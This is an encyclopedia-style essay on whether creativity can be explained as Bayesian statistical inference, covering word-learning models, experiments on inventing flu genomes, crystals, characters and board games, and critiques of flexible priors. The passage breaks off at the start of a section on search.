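# Whether human creativity can be explained as statistical inference, and what that would imply about machines

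## Creativity, Bayesian inference and three versions of the claim

Creativity is the ability to produce things that are both new and valuable, such as a theorem, a recipe, a tune or a high-jump technique. Philosophers have wondered since Plato whether anyone could explain it. Since about 2010 some cognitive scientists have proposed that creative thought is a kind of statistical inference. On their account, a person learns from limited experience which things are likely in some domain, then produces new things by drawing on those probabilities or searching through them. Critics reply that this leaves out where new ideas come from, what makes an idea worth having, or who deserves the credit for it. The dispute also concerns machines, since many of them learn statistically too.

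### What counts as creative

Most psychologists use what they call the standard definition, under which a creative product is both new and valuable. Novelty is not enough because, as Kant remarked, there can be original nonsense. A random string of letters, for example, may be new but worthless. The philosophers Paul and Stokes, in *Attributing Creativity*, point out that the definition is popular partly because experimenters can measure both novelty and value. When an experimenter sets a problem, a valuable answer is one that helps to solve it, and a new answer is one the participant has not given before.

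Some cases are hard to reconcile with the value condition. A sadist may invent a torture device that is ingenious, new and good for nobody. Livingston's *Explicating 'creativity'* requires only that the creator devise an effective means to some end, whatever the end is worth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023), Alison Hills and Alexander Bird would go further and say that even a device that failed to torture could be creative, provided it was new and came about in the right way. Livingston's reading suits psychology best, since a psychologist can explain how someone designed the device without approving of it.

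Other writers add conditions. Simonton (2012), in *Taking the U.S. Patent Office Criteria Seriously*, adapts the criteria of novelty, utility and surprise from American patent law and multiplies them, so an idea with no surprise scores zero however useful it is. Paul and Stokes favour the agency condition, which says that only something that acts on its own aims can be creative, while *Creativity Reconsidered* (2026) rejects it.

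Whether something is novel depends on whom it is new to. Livingston compares three high jumpers. Valeriy Brumel set six world records in the early 1960s with the ordinary straddle technique, which was a great feat but not a creative one. Richard Fosbury worked out a way of going over backwards and won Olympic gold with it in 1968. Debbie Brill, a Canadian, came up with much the same jump about two years after Fosbury, without having heard of his. It would be odd to call Fosbury creative but not Brill, who did the same inventive work.

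The philosopher and cognitive scientist Margaret Boden supplied the terms most people now use for this distinction. In *Creativity in a Nutshell*, she calls an idea psychologically creative if it is new to the person who has it, and historically creative if, as far as anyone knows, no one has had it before. Fosbury's jump was both, while Brill's was only psychologically creative. Boden thinks psychologists should care about psychological novelty, because they want to know how a person managed to think of something new to them. That is also all a statistical theory of creativity could hope to explain, because no theory of what went on in Brill's head could predict whether someone on another continent got there first. People do care who was first, as the long quarrel between the followers of Newton and Leibniz over the calculus shows, but settling that quarrel would tell us little about how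 either man thought.

Boden also distinguishes three ways creative ideas come about. The simplest is to combine familiar ideas in an unfamiliar way, as Niels Bohr did in comparing an atom to the solar system. Boden insists that the two ideas need some intelligible link for anyone to value the combination, so this differs from shaking marbles in a bag.

The other two ways involve what Boden calls a conceptual space, a style of thinking with its own elements and rules for combining them, such as the sonnet, tonal harmony or chess. In exploratory creativity, someone finds a new possibility that the rules already allow. Dickens did this when he called Scrooge "a squeezing, wrenching, grasping, scraping, clutching, covetous old sinner", since English grammar had always allowed that many adjectives before a noun. Transformational creativity is rarer and more startling, because the creator changes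 the rules so that previously impossible ideas become possible. Schoenberg did this by dropping the requirement that a piece of music begin and end in the same key. Boden compares exploring to turning down a lane the driver had never noticed, though it was on the map, and transforming to something more like re-routing the motorway.

The boundary between exploring and transforming is gradual, since a creator can change a rule slightly or overturn it. *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) still starts from this classification and builds a test around the first kind, combination. Transformation seems the hardest of the three for a statistical theory to explain, because the theory has to account for where the new rules came from.

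### Learning a word from three Dalmatians

Here, statistical inference means Bayesian inference, which uses Bayes' rule to revise the probabilities of competing hypotheses in light of evidence. The standard example comes from research on how children learn words.

A child sees a Dalmatian run past and hears an adult call it a "fep". The word might mean Dalmatian, dog or animal. As Xu and Tenenbaum (2007) point out in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, it might also mean spotted thing, or all dogs plus the Lone Ranger's horse. The adult then calls two more Dalmatians feps. Every hypothesis that fitted the first Dalmatian also fits the second and third, so logic alone can't rule any of them out. Yet most people feel that "fep" now probably means Dalmatian, because if it meant dog, it would be a strange coincidence that all three examples were Dalmatians.

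Bayes' rule turns that feeling into arithmetic. Write h for a hypothesis and d for the data:

P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the hypotheses)

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis h before the evidence d is considered. P(d | h) is the likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(h | d) is the posterior, the probability of the hypothesis after the evidence is considered. The hypothesis space is the set of hypotheses to which the learner gives some probability.

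Suppose the child considers only two meanings. "Dog" has a prior of 0.9, since children hear far more words for everyday categories than for breeds, and it covers 100 animals in the neighbourhood. "Dalmatian" has a prior of 0.1 and covers 10. Suppose also that the adult picks examples at random from whatever the word covers, and may pick the same animal twice. The chance of picking any given Dalmatian is then 1 in 100 if the word means "dog" and 1 in 10 if it means "Dalmatian". Each further Dalmatian multiplies the probability of the examples under each meaning by the same fraction again.

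| Dalmatians seen | "Dog": prior × likelihood | "Dalmatian": prior × likelihood | Posterior for "Dalmatian" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 × 1/100 = 0.009 | 0.1 × 1/10 = 0.01 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.9 × 1/10,000 = 0.00009 | 0.1 × 1/100 = 0.001 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.9 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.0000009 | 0.1 × 1/1,000 = 0.0001 | 0.99 |

After one example, the child should find the narrow and broad meanings about equally likely. After three, the child should be almost certain of the narrow meaning, even though it started out nine times less likely. This follows from what Xu and Tenenbaum call the size principle. A smaller category gives more probability to each of its members, and this advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples. The child can also use the posterior to decide how far to extend the word. The probability that a poodle is a fep is the total posterior probability of all the hypotheses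 that include poodles, which here falls from 0.47 after one example to less than 0.01 after three.

This inference depends heavily on two assumptions. The first is that the adult picked the examples at random from the feps. If the adult had instead pointed at whatever happened to run past and said truthfully whether it was a fep, three Dalmatians would be equally probable under both hypotheses and the posterior would stay at 0.1. The second assumption is the prior, which must contain strong expectations if the learner is to learn from little data. Xu and Tenenbaum show that a learner who gave the same prior to every possible set of objects would always favour the set that contained just the examples seen so far, and so would never apply the word to anything new.

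People behave roughly as the arithmetic suggests. Xu and Tenenbaum showed 22 students photographs of animals, vegetables and vehicles, gave them a made-up word for one or three of the objects, and asked them to pick out the other objects it named. After one example, the students extended the word to other members of the same everyday category (other dogs, in the case of the Dalmatian) 76% of the time. After three near-identical examples, they did so 16% of the time. Three- and four-year-olds went from 40% to 6% in a version where the experimenter named the single object three times. Because all the children heard the word equally often, this drop counts against a simpler theory in which children tally how often a word and a kind of object occur together.

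Later tests of the result were mixed. In 2011 Spencer, Perone, Smith and Samuelson reported that the effect reversed when the examples appeared one after another instead of side by side, which suggested that people were just comparing pictures. In *Still Suspicious* (2018), Lewis and Frank ran 12 experiments with 600 participants, varying the timing and three other details of the procedure. They reproduced both earlier findings and traced the difference to the order of the trials. The effect was large when people saw the single example first, but vanished or reversed slightly when the sets of three came first. Lewis and Frank suggest that people who had already seen three Dalmatians did not treat the later, lone Dalmatian as the only evidence they had. So the effect is real, but a model that treats each trial separately will miss part of what participants are reasoning about.

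Learning what "fep" means is not inventing anything, but a learner who ends up with probabilities over possible things can use them to produce things as well as to recognise them. *A probabilistic account of exemplar and category generation* (Jern and Kemp, 2013) models invention as sampling, that is, drawing an item at random in proportion to its learned probability.

### The problem a mind solves and the steps it takes

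Psychologists first compared people with Bayes' rule in the 1950s and 1960s. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, they found that people revised their beliefs in the right direction but too slowly. In 1972, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed that people asked to judge probabilities could be led to ignore background frequencies, and enthusiasm for the approach faded.

In 1987 Roger Shepard revived the Bayesian account of the mind by studying how people generalise, for instance from one object to a similar one, rather than asking them for probabilities. He derived the best possible solution from Bayes' rule and found that it matched the behaviour of humans and other animals. In 1990 John Anderson made this into a general method called rational analysis, in which researchers work out what problem the mind has to solve, derive the ideal solution, and see whether people's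 behaviour fits it. Joshua Tenenbaum and Thomas Griffiths extended the method around 2000 to learning concepts from a few examples, and the word-learning model grew out of that work.

Claims of this sort are easy to misread, but a distinction drawn by the vision scientist David Marr helps. Marr held that one can study any system that processes information at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what a good solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the steps it takes and the representations it uses. The implementation level concerns the physical material, such as neurons or silicon, that carries out those steps. Xu and Tenenbaum state that their model belongs to the first level, and they do not suppose that a four-year-old does the model's calculations. A child who followed the rule of thumb "if several examples look alike, pick the narrowest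 category that covers them" would make much the same choices, and the Bayesian model would describe that child about as well.

Critics have objected to this gap between the levels, and also to the priors. In the worked example, raising the prior for "dog" from 0.9 to 0.9999 lowers the probability of "Dalmatian" after the same three examples to about 0.09. A modeller who chooses the prior after seeing the data can therefore fit many results, so a good fit is weak evidence for the model. Modellers usually reply by setting the prior from independent evidence. Griffiths and Tenenbaum did this in 2006 for predictions about everyday quantities, such as how long a cake takes to bake, by measuring how those quantities are distributed. Xu and Tenenbaum built their hypothesis space from the students' ratings of how similar the objects were. This also constrains the model, but less tightly, because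 they had told the students to base these ratings on the features that had mattered to them in the word task.

### Descriptive, mechanistic and reductive claims

"Creativity is statistical inference" can mean at least three things, and the evidence needed for each is different.

The descriptive claim is that a probabilistic model fits creative behaviour, meaning that the things people come up with, taken together, have roughly the distribution the model predicts. This claim is at Marr's computational level. It could be true of people who had nothing resembling a probability in their heads, just as the child with the rule of thumb fits the word-learning model.

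The mechanistic claim is that the mind actually performs statistical inference, by representing likely things in some form and sampling or searching among them. Jern and Kemp distinguish this from the descriptive claim within a single paper. Some of their models propose that people sample from learned distributions but leave the mechanism open, while another specifies that the mind chooses a new object's parts one at a time. In *Evolution in Mind*, Suchow, Bourgin and Griffiths argue for a different mechanism, in which creative thinking is a random search whose steps approximate Bayesian inference. Supporting such claims requires traces of the process as well as a match to the finished products. These traces could include the wrong answers people give on the way to a right one, and a rival process should predict different ones.

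The reductive claim is that probabilities, together with sampling or search, fully explain creativity. Few researchers assert this outright. Griffiths, Chater, Kemp and colleagues (2010) come as close as most when they write that most of cognition "requires uncertain conjecture from partial or noisy information", but they don't say this of all cognition, and a task that requires conjecture may require other things too. In *How to grow a mind*, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2011) write in a similar spirit that probabilistic models can address "some of the deepest questions" about human thought. People criticize the reductive claim more often than they defend it, and much of the criticism of statistical accounts in general applies only to this version. Someone who thinks that a good idea needs a sense of what is worth doing, and that no probability supplies it, can still accept that a sampling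 model predicts which new salads people will invent.

Boden's position shows that the options do not fall on a single scale. Boden holds that concepts from computing can explain how creativity is possible, and that the brain "doesn't do it by magic". But Boden's explanations largely concern rules, such as a grammar for designing houses in the style of Frank Lloyd Wright, and ways of exploring and altering them. The failure of the statistical account would not refute these explanations.

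Others doubt that science can explain creativity at all. Plato had Socrates say that poets compose while a god possesses them, and Kant thought that artistic genius works without any rule that one could state. In 1985 the philosopher John Hospers argued that creativity is too various and too complex to explain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a surgeon's movements and a tennis player's are also complex and unlike each other, yet nobody concludes that bodily movement is beyond explanation. The worry about rules confuses explaining how something happens with giving instructions for doing it. Biologists can explain how a bat finds its way by echo without teaching anyone to do the same. Creativity also looked inexplicable largely because it was unpredictable, and a probabilistic theory can allow for this by predicting how often ideas of a certain kind will occur while leaving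 the next idea unpredictable.

### The question about machines

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's design for a mechanical computer, had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". People still quote the remark to close the subject of computers and creativity, but Boden (1994), in *Precis of The creative mind*, used it to separate four questions: whether ideas from computing can help us understand human creativity, whether a computer could ever do things that at least appear creative, whether a computer could recognise creativity, and whether a computer could really be creative. Boden's *Computer models of creativity* (2000) set the last question aside as philosophical and irrelevant to the psychology, though Boden's own answer at the time was no.

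The statistical account of creativity is a proposed answer to the first question. What it implies for the others depends on which version is true and on what one requires of a creator. Suppose that people invent by drawing on probabilities they have learned, and that a machine also learns probabilities from data. Is the machine then doing what people do? If it is, or if it produces new and valuable things in a different way, is it creative?

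## Inventing by sampling from what has been learned

Jern and Kemp offer the most direct statistical model of invention, which treats it as sampling from learned probabilities. Their opening example is Robert Cobb, who owned the Brown Derby restaurant in Hollywood. Late one night, Cobb searched the kitchen for something to eat and combined avocado, lettuce, bacon, a hard-boiled egg and other ingredients to make the first Cobb salad. On Jern and Kemp's account, Cobb knew from experience what salads tend to be like, and he created a new kind by sampling from that knowledge.

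Making a salad takes more knowledge than recognising one. If every Greek salad contains olives and no Caesar salad does, a diner can tell them apart by looking for olives, but a cook also needs to know the other ingredients. Most earlier models of how people use categories dealt only with telling categories apart, and many learned only the boundary between two categories, which is not enough to make a new example of either. A generative model learns the whole probability distribution, so it can both classify examples and make new ones.

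### From examples to a new category

Suppose that someone is learning about plants. Let θ (theta) stand for the properties of one species, namely the average height of its plants and how much they vary. After seeing plants x₁ to xₙ, the learner can use Bayes' rule to work out how probable each value of θ is:

P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ) ∝ P(x₁ | θ) × … × P(xₙ | θ) × P(θ)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", and the likelihoods multiply because the model assumes that each plant is an independent draw from the species. To imagine another plant of the same species, the learner draws a value of θ from this posterior and then draws a plant, x*, from P(x* | θ). Repeating this many times produces plants in these proportions:

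P(x* | x₁, …, xₙ) = the sum, over all values of θ, of P(x* | θ) × P(θ | x₁, …, xₙ)

(Strictly this is an integral, since heights vary continuously.)

Inventing a new species repeats the procedure one level up. The learner treats the known species as examples of something more general, whose properties we can call φ (phi). These include how widely the averages of different species scatter and how much plants of the same species usually vary. With m known species,

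P(φ, θ₁, …, θₘ | all the plants) ∝ P(φ) × P(θ₁ | φ) × P(plants of species 1 | θ₁) × … × P(θₘ | φ) × P(plants of species m | θₘ)

The learner draws φ from this posterior, draws a new species θ* from P(θ* | φ), and finally draws plants from P(x* | θ*).

Suppose the learner knows three plant species, with average heights of 10, 20 and 30 cm. Each has a standard deviation of 2 cm, so about two-thirds of its plants are within 2 cm of its average. If the averages follow a bell curve, the natural estimate is that the curve has a mean of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 10 cm. The learner expects a new species to have a standard deviation of 2 cm, since all three known species do. To invent one, the learner draws an average from the bell curve, say 26 cm, and then draws plants around that average, say 24.7, 26.4 and 28.1 cm tall. About two-thirds of the species invented this way would average between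 10 and 30 cm, and only about one in forty would average more than 40 cm. The full calculation makes extreme species more likely, because three examples are little evidence of how much averages vary.

The two levels matter because a learner who pooled all the plants would find an average of 20 cm and a standard deviation of about 8 cm. That learner would then invent a "species" whose plants differed from one another about as much as the three species do.

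The example also shows a weakness of the model, which does not favour new categories that differ from known ones. The bell curve is highest at 20 cm, so the most likely average for a new species is that of a species the learner already knows. *PACKER* (Conaway and Austerweil, 2017) proposes a rival model that does favour difference. It assumes that people remember individual examples, and that members of an invented category should resemble each other and differ from members of existing categories. In the accompanying behavioural study, both kinds of similarity strongly affected what people invented. So people asked for a new category seem to steer away from the old ones, which drawing from φ alone would not lead them to do.

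### Flu genomes and crystals

In their first pair of experiments, Jern and Kemp asked people directly for new examples. They gave 30 students a set of index cards, each showing four capital letters arranged in a circle, and said that each card was the genome of a flu strain seen that year. They also said there was money for a vaccine against only one more strain. The students had to make their three best guesses at a strain that was likely to appear but was not on the cards.

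Nobody told the students that the letters came in pairs. For example, the top and bottom letters might always form one of four pairs, and the left and right letters one of another four. That allowed 16 combinations, of which the students saw eight. The 16 letters can fill the four positions in 65,536 ways, but the eight unseen combinations made up 57% of the guesses and were the eight most common. Among the other guesses, one came up twice and the rest once each.

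This shows that people recombine parts, but they could do that without paying attention to probabilities. So Jern and Kemp ran the experiment again with 30 more students and made some pairs more common than others. For each position, one pair appeared on three cards, two pairs appeared on two cards each, and one appeared on a single card. If people draw pairs in proportion to how often they have seen them, they should combine the two most common pairs nine times as often as the two rarest (3 × 3 against 1 × 1). The combination of the two most common pairs was the most popular guess, followed by combinations of pairs of middling frequency. The exception was the combination of the two rarest pairs, which the students produced about as often as other unlikely combinations. Several wrote that they were trying to balance the letters, which a random draw wouldn't do.

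Jern and Kemp compared their model with several rivals:

- One rival treats each letter separately and learns nothing about pairs. Most of its guesses mixed up the pairs in ways that people's did not.
- Another learns which pairs are allowed but ignores how often they occur. It did reasonably well when the pairs were equally common, but it couldn't explain the second experiment.
- A third copies a remembered card and changes something. Changing a single letter usually breaks a pair, so this model produced too few of the combinations that students favoured. When students rated new cards, they also preferred unseen combinations of the right pairs to old cards with one letter altered.
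- The last tries out arrangements at random and keeps those that look like flu genomes. It matches people's guesses only if it goes through about 16,000 arrangements to find three guesses in the first experiment, and about 41,000 in the second, which is hardly plausible for a student at a table.

Some students drew their guesses on a graphics tablet, which recorded the order and timing of the letters. In the first experiment, 77% of these drawings began with two letters that formed a complete pair, compared with 33% expected by chance. Of these, 81% had their longest pause between the two pairs. In the second experiment, the figures were 88% and 69%. This is some evidence that people sample one part at a time, though a student who copied a card and swapped one whole pair might well write the letters in the same order.

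The averages also don't show how divided the students were. In the first experiment, almost everyone made either three guesses of the expected kind or none. The model describes the first group well but doesn't explain what the others were doing.

The second pair of experiments tested how people invent categories. Jern and Kemp showed 22 students two types of crystal from an imaginary planet, with four crystals of each type, and asked them to make six crystals of a third type by adjusting sliders for length, hue and saturation (how strong the colour is). Crystals of the same type had the same hue. Depending on the condition, saturation increased with length, decreased with length, or was only loosely related to it.

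The students' inventions kept these patterns. The average correlation between length and saturation was 0.70 where the examples had a positive correlation, −0.71 where they had a negative one and 0.22 where they had almost none. Hue hardly varied within an invented type, although the students were free to vary it. Like the fourth plant species, the invented types had a new average but the old pattern of variation. To check that students weren't just copying, Jern and Kemp had another 23 students make crystals in a range of lengths that the examples had not covered. Most of them still preserved the correlation, though less consistently.

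As in the flu experiments, people's examples were more orderly than random draws would be. Many people made crystals that covered the whole range of lengths and lined them up by size. They seem to have wanted their six crystals to represent the type well, which independent draws don't guarantee. Jern and Kemp accept that a better model would have to choose examples as a set, and they present sampling as only part of an explanation of creativity.

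The evidence against copying is weaker than it first appears. Copying a card and swapping whole pairs would produce the flu results, and copying a whole type of crystal and shifting it along the scale of lengths would produce the crystal results. Jern and Kemp answer that swapping pairs in proportion to their frequency is their own model in another form. They also point out that when examples are points in a space, such as heights on a line, copying a remembered example and changing it slightly is mathematically the same as sampling from a distribution with a small hump around each example. This equivalence supports the descriptive claim but makes the mechanistic claim harder to establish.

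### Characters as small programs

A handwritten letter records the movement that made it, whereas salads and flu genomes are lists of parts. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) uses this fact in a model that represents a character as a small program for drawing it.

To invent a character, the model first draws the number of strokes and the number of smaller movements in each stroke. It picks these movements one after another from a library, with each choice depending on the last, and then sets their shape and size. Each stroke can start in a place of its own or at the beginning, end or middle of an earlier stroke. The finished program is a type of character, such as the letter A. Running it gives one drawing of that character, and because the model adds some unsteadiness of the hand and slight distortions of the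 whole, every run gives a slightly different drawing. If ψ (psi) is the program, θ the movements made on one occasion and I the resulting image, then for a single drawing

P(ψ, θ, I) = P(ψ) × P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ)

and each further drawing of the same character multiplies in another P(θ | ψ) × P(I | θ). This is the same structure as for the plants, with characters in place of species and drawings in place of plants.

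To learn a character from a single image, the model searches for the programs most likely to have produced it. There are too many programs to check them all, so it quickly proposes some candidates and refines the best, which only approximates Bayesian inference. The prior comes from 964 characters in 30 alphabets, for which the researchers had recordings of the pen's movements as well as images. These belong to Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 writing systems that they had assembled for the purpose. They tested the model on alphabets outside those 30.

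They first tested recognition by showing people one image of a new character and asking them to find the same character among 20 drawings. People were wrong 4.5% of the time, the model 3.3%, and a neural network of the kind then best at recognising objects 13.5%. When the researchers cut the number of alphabets used for training from 30 to five, the model's error rate rose only to about 4%, while the network's rose above 20%.

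The researchers tested invention with what they called visual Turing tests. People and the model each saw one new character and drew new examples of it. Judges then compared nine drawings by people with nine by the model and said which set came from the machine. In other versions, people and the model invented a new character to fit a foreign alphabet, or one with no alphabet to go by. A judge who couldn't tell the difference would be right half the time. The researchers also tested versions of the model with parts removed to find out which parts mattered.

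| What the judges compared | Full model | Model limited to one stroke | Model without part of its learned prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| New examples of a given character | 52% | 65% | 80% |
| Films of a character as the pen draws it | 59% | – | 71% |
| New characters for a given alphabet | 49% | – | 69% |
| New characters with no alphabet given | 51% | 68% | 64% |

The percentages show how often judges correctly identified the machine. The full model came close to 50% on everything except the films, and removing an ingredient always made the machine easier to identify. The 51% for characters with no alphabet comes from a version that reused strokes from the background characters. When the model drew entirely new characters from its prior, judges were right 57% of the time.

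The 49% for new characters in a given alphabet is less impressive than it looks. Of the 35 judges, eight did reliably better than chance and ten did reliably worse. A judge who is reliably wrong can see a difference between the two sets but has mistaken which one is human. So about half the judges could distinguish the model's characters from people's, and the average came out at 49% because the two groups' results cancelled out. For new examples of a given character, by contrast, only 3 of 48 judges did reliably better than chance.

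*Diffusion Models as Artists* (2023) points out that the people who drew the Omniglot characters were told to copy them as accurately as possible, which left little room for creativity. It also objects that the visual Turing test does not measure diversity, so a model could pass by producing safe, similar drawings. Judges who see nine drawings at a time have some chance of noticing the similarity, but the test still doesn't measure it.

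*The Omniglot challenge* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2019) reviewed the work that followed and found that neural networks had improved at recognising characters, though largely on easier versions of the task. One network had an error rate of 4.0% when the choices came from different alphabets, but 13.7% when they all came from the same alphabet, as in the original test. The review found much less progress on inventing characters. The networks that tried to extend an alphabet often drew blurred shapes without clear strokes, and no new model had attempted all the tasks.

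Zou and Kurtz (2024), in *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for 'True' One-Shot Concept Learning*, then used a much simpler model. It treats the inked points of one character as a cloud, fits a few bell-shaped clusters to them, and samples more points from each cluster to fill out that part of the character. A small neural network trained on the results then blends parts of different characters into new ones. The model doesn't represent pens or strokes and uses no background alphabets, yet human judges found its characters broadly indistinguishable from people's. If a model that doesn't represent drawing can also fool judges, then fooling judges can't show that people invent letters by assembling drawing programs.

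Better evidence about the process comes from music. Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, had people learn melodies note by note, recall them, and choose how other melodies might continue. In their model, a learner stores a melody as a short program, such as "go up three steps from D", and keeps a library of useful pieces to reuse in later melodies. When people misremembered a melody, they tended to simplify it in the way that compact programs would. They also reacted more slowly at the points where the model switched from one piece of program to another. The model predicted both recall and continuations better than rival models that memorised chunks of melody or applied fixed rules. Continuing a melody is a modest kind of invention, but the model fits people's errors and hesitations as well as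 the continuations they chose.

### Inventing a board game

People in these experiments mostly had to produce something that belonged with the examples, but inventors usually also want their inventions to be good. In *Generation and Evaluation in the Human Invention Process* (2025), Collins, Todd and colleagues studied 484 people who each invented a board game. Participants first rated 11 two-player grid games, either for fun or for fairness, without playing them. One was noughts and crosses, and the other ten came from a bank of 120 variants, with rules such as "first person to 3 in a row loses". Each participant then had at least a minute to make up a new game they would find fun.

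Collins and colleagues suggest that people do this in two stages. They think of a game that sounds like the ones they know, and then imagine playing it to see whether it would be any good. The score for a game g combines the two:

score(g) = log P(g) + w × U(g)

P(g) is the probability that someone would propose the game, given the games they had just seen. To estimate it, the researchers translated the games into a formal language for describing board games and measured the probability that a language model (Meta's Llama 3.1) assigned to the result. U(g) is an estimate of how much fun the game would be. It comes from a program that plays the game against itself as a novice might, and depends on whether the game is balanced, rewarding to think about, and neither too long nor too short. The weight w determines how much U(g) counts. Each game's probability is then proportional to e raised to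 its score, which amounts to multiplying P(g) by a factor that grows with fun.

When w is 0, the model is a pure sampling account, in which people propose what seems likely. The best fit to the participants' games was w = 5.7. At that weight, someone is about 18 times as likely to produce a game with a fun score of 0.67 as an equally obvious game with a score of 0.16. Participants invented games with both of these scores. The game that scored 0.67, which its inventor called "double trouble", is played on a 10 × 10 board. Both players place two tiles per turn, and five in a row wins. The game that scored 0.16 requires six in a row, diagonally or vertically, on a 12 × 12 board.

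Including fun improved the fit by far more than one extra parameter would by chance. The language model also assigned about the same probability to the participants' games as to games the researchers had generated at random. The participants' games differed in that the program predicted they would be more fun. That counts against the idea that people only sample from what they have learned, or at least against this way of estimating what they have learned. The result leaves open how people search for better ideas and where their standards for a good game come from.

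The participants drew on the examples, but some went beyond them. About 18% of those who had seen a game with two moves per turn invented one of their own, compared with 3% of those who had not. Although every winning condition they had seen involved a line of pieces, 4.8% of participants invented games about making a shape, such as an L or a plus sign. Those who took longer also tended to stray further from the examples.

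Collins and colleagues call these inventions truly novel, in the sense that nobody could make them by recombining the games in the study. They are less clearly new to the people who invented them, since anyone who has played Tetris has fitted L shapes into a grid. The researchers used a language model partly because it brings in knowledge from outside the experiment. That makes the model more realistic but also makes it harder to tell whether an idea was imagined or remembered.

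The authors call their results preliminary and list several caveats. They could analyse only 402 of the 484 games, because the rest were too large or impossible to express in their formal language. They saw only the finished games, not the ones people thought of and dropped. Participants had no financial incentive to invent a good game, and some invented silly ones. People may also judge whether a game sounds fun without imagining anyone playing it. One participant described at length a game of five in a row on a 5 × 5 board, which sounds lively but would almost always end in a draw. Since the study compared a model that evaluates games with one that doesn't, it gives good reason to think people evaluate their ideas, but much less reason to think they do it by simulating play.

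### Whether Bayesian models can fit anything

The objection about freely chosen priors could also undermine these results. In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis accused Bayesian modellers of telling "just so" stories, since modellers can adjust the priors, the likelihoods and the value of each outcome until the model fits. A year earlier, Matt Jones and Bradley Love had criticised "Bayesian fundamentalism", their term for explaining behaviour as rational inference with little regard for how the mind works.

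The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus made the objection concrete by examining an experiment with babies. Gweon, Tenenbaum and Schulz had shown 15-month-olds a box of blue and yellow balls, taken out three blue ones, and squeezed them to make them squeak. They then handed each baby a yellow ball. When most of the balls in the box were blue, 80% of the babies squeezed the yellow one. When most were yellow, only 33% did. The experimenters' explanation was that picking three blue balls from a mostly yellow box looks deliberate, which suggests that only the blue ones squeak.

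The model behind this explanation includes two possibilities about the balls (all squeak, or only the blue ones) and two about the experimenter (picking from all the balls, or only from those that squeak). If a quarter of the balls are blue, the chance of picking three blue ones at random is about 1 in 64. If all four combinations have the same prior, the probability that the yellow ball squeaks is 0.37 for the mostly blue box and 0.03 for the mostly yellow one, a difference in the right direction. If the babies never consider that the experimenter might be choosing squeaky balls on purpose, the probability is 0.5 for both boxes, and the model predicts no difference.

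In *The Hypothesis Space in Gweon, Tenenbaum, and Schulz (2010)*, Davis and Marcus (2014) argue that the choice of hypotheses was arbitrary. They list other things a baby might suppose about the balls and the experimenter, which give 43 distinct possibilities. By including some and leaving out others, a modeller could construct more than 7,560 models that Davis and Marcus consider reasonable. A baby might also think that whoever filled the box put in more balls of the squeakier colour, or that the rarer colour must be special. Ideas like these bring the number of models above 50,000. Davis and Marcus don't show that all these models would fit the babies' behaviour, and many surely wouldn't, but finding one that fits is not very impressive when there are so many to choose from.

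In the number game, people see a few numbers that satisfy a hidden rule, such as 66 and 78, and guess which other numbers satisfy it. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) describes a Bayesian model of this game in which the researchers adjusted 5,084 prior weights to match people's answers, with a small penalty for departing too far from an even spread. This is a sensible way to predict people's answers, but the resulting prior is largely a summary of those answers, so it can't also explain them.

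Griffiths, Chater and colleagues, in *How the Bayesians Got Their Beliefs (and What Those Beliefs Actually Are)* (2012), replied to Bowers and Davis by distinguishing models from frameworks. A model makes definite assumptions about a particular task, and an experiment can show it is wrong. A framework is a set of tools for building models. No experiment can directly refute the Bayesian framework, just as none can directly refute the theory of evolution by natural selection or the idea that thought emerges from networks of simple units. Scientists judge a framework by whether its models keep making new predictions that prove true or keep needing repairs.

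Griffiths and colleagues also deny that Bayesian models are unusually flexible. Someone building a neural network must choose its architecture, learning rule and training examples, and these choices matter as much as a prior does. The Bayesian's choices attract criticism because they are explicit. They also point to independently measured priors, as in the study of everyday quantities, and to the many Bayesian papers that compare their models with non-Bayesian ones.

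It's fair to point out that other models are just as flexible, but that doesn't make a good fit any stronger as evidence. It means that neural networks deserve the same suspicion. The distinction between models and frameworks is more helpful, though it is awkward for the claim that creativity is statistical inference. If that claim describes a framework, no experiment on flu genomes or board games could refute it. Such experiments can only test particular models, and the general claim gains or loses support depending on how those models do.

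Lake and colleagues' model of characters is the least open to the objection that its prior was chosen to fit the results. The prior came from alphabets that the researchers did not use in the tests, and they did not tune it to match the characters that people invented. They did decide in advance that characters consist of strokes, smaller movements and ways of joining them, but they tested some of these decisions by removing parts of the model, which then performed worse.

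The flu experiments mostly avoid this problem too. Jern and Kemp's model had to discover the pairs from among 15 possible ways of grouping four positions. A prediction that picks out eight arrangements from 65,536 could easily have failed, and the prediction about the rarest pairs did fail. The experiments are limited in a different way, because Jern and Kemp made the cards by combining parts at random, which is the process their model assumes. So the experiments show that people can invent by sampling parts when the world is put together that way, but not that Robert Cobb did so.

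The crystal experiment is more open to criticism, because Jern and Kemp set by hand how much a new category could differ from the old ones. They let its average differ a lot but its pattern of variation only a little. These settings made it likely from the start that the model would give a new type of crystal the old correlations, so the experiment largely tested whether people also expect this. Most do, but it is still unclear where they got that expectation.

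Collins and colleagues adjusted only one number, the weight on fun, to match the games that people invented. The proposal probabilities and the method of scoring fun came from existing models, so nobody could have chosen a prior to suit the results. But the prior is inside a language model, where nobody can inspect it as Davis and Marcus inspected the four hypotheses about squeaky balls. Collins and colleagues say that how to interpret language models as models of the mind is still an open question.

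## Inventing by proposing ideas and selecting among them

The people who invented board games seem to have thought of games and then judged how much fun they would be. We can expect creative thinking in general to involve these two stages, because outside small laboratory tasks no mind could calculate the probability of every possible idea. A mind that approximates Bayesian inference therefore has to search, considering a few ideas at a time.

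### Why a mind would have to search

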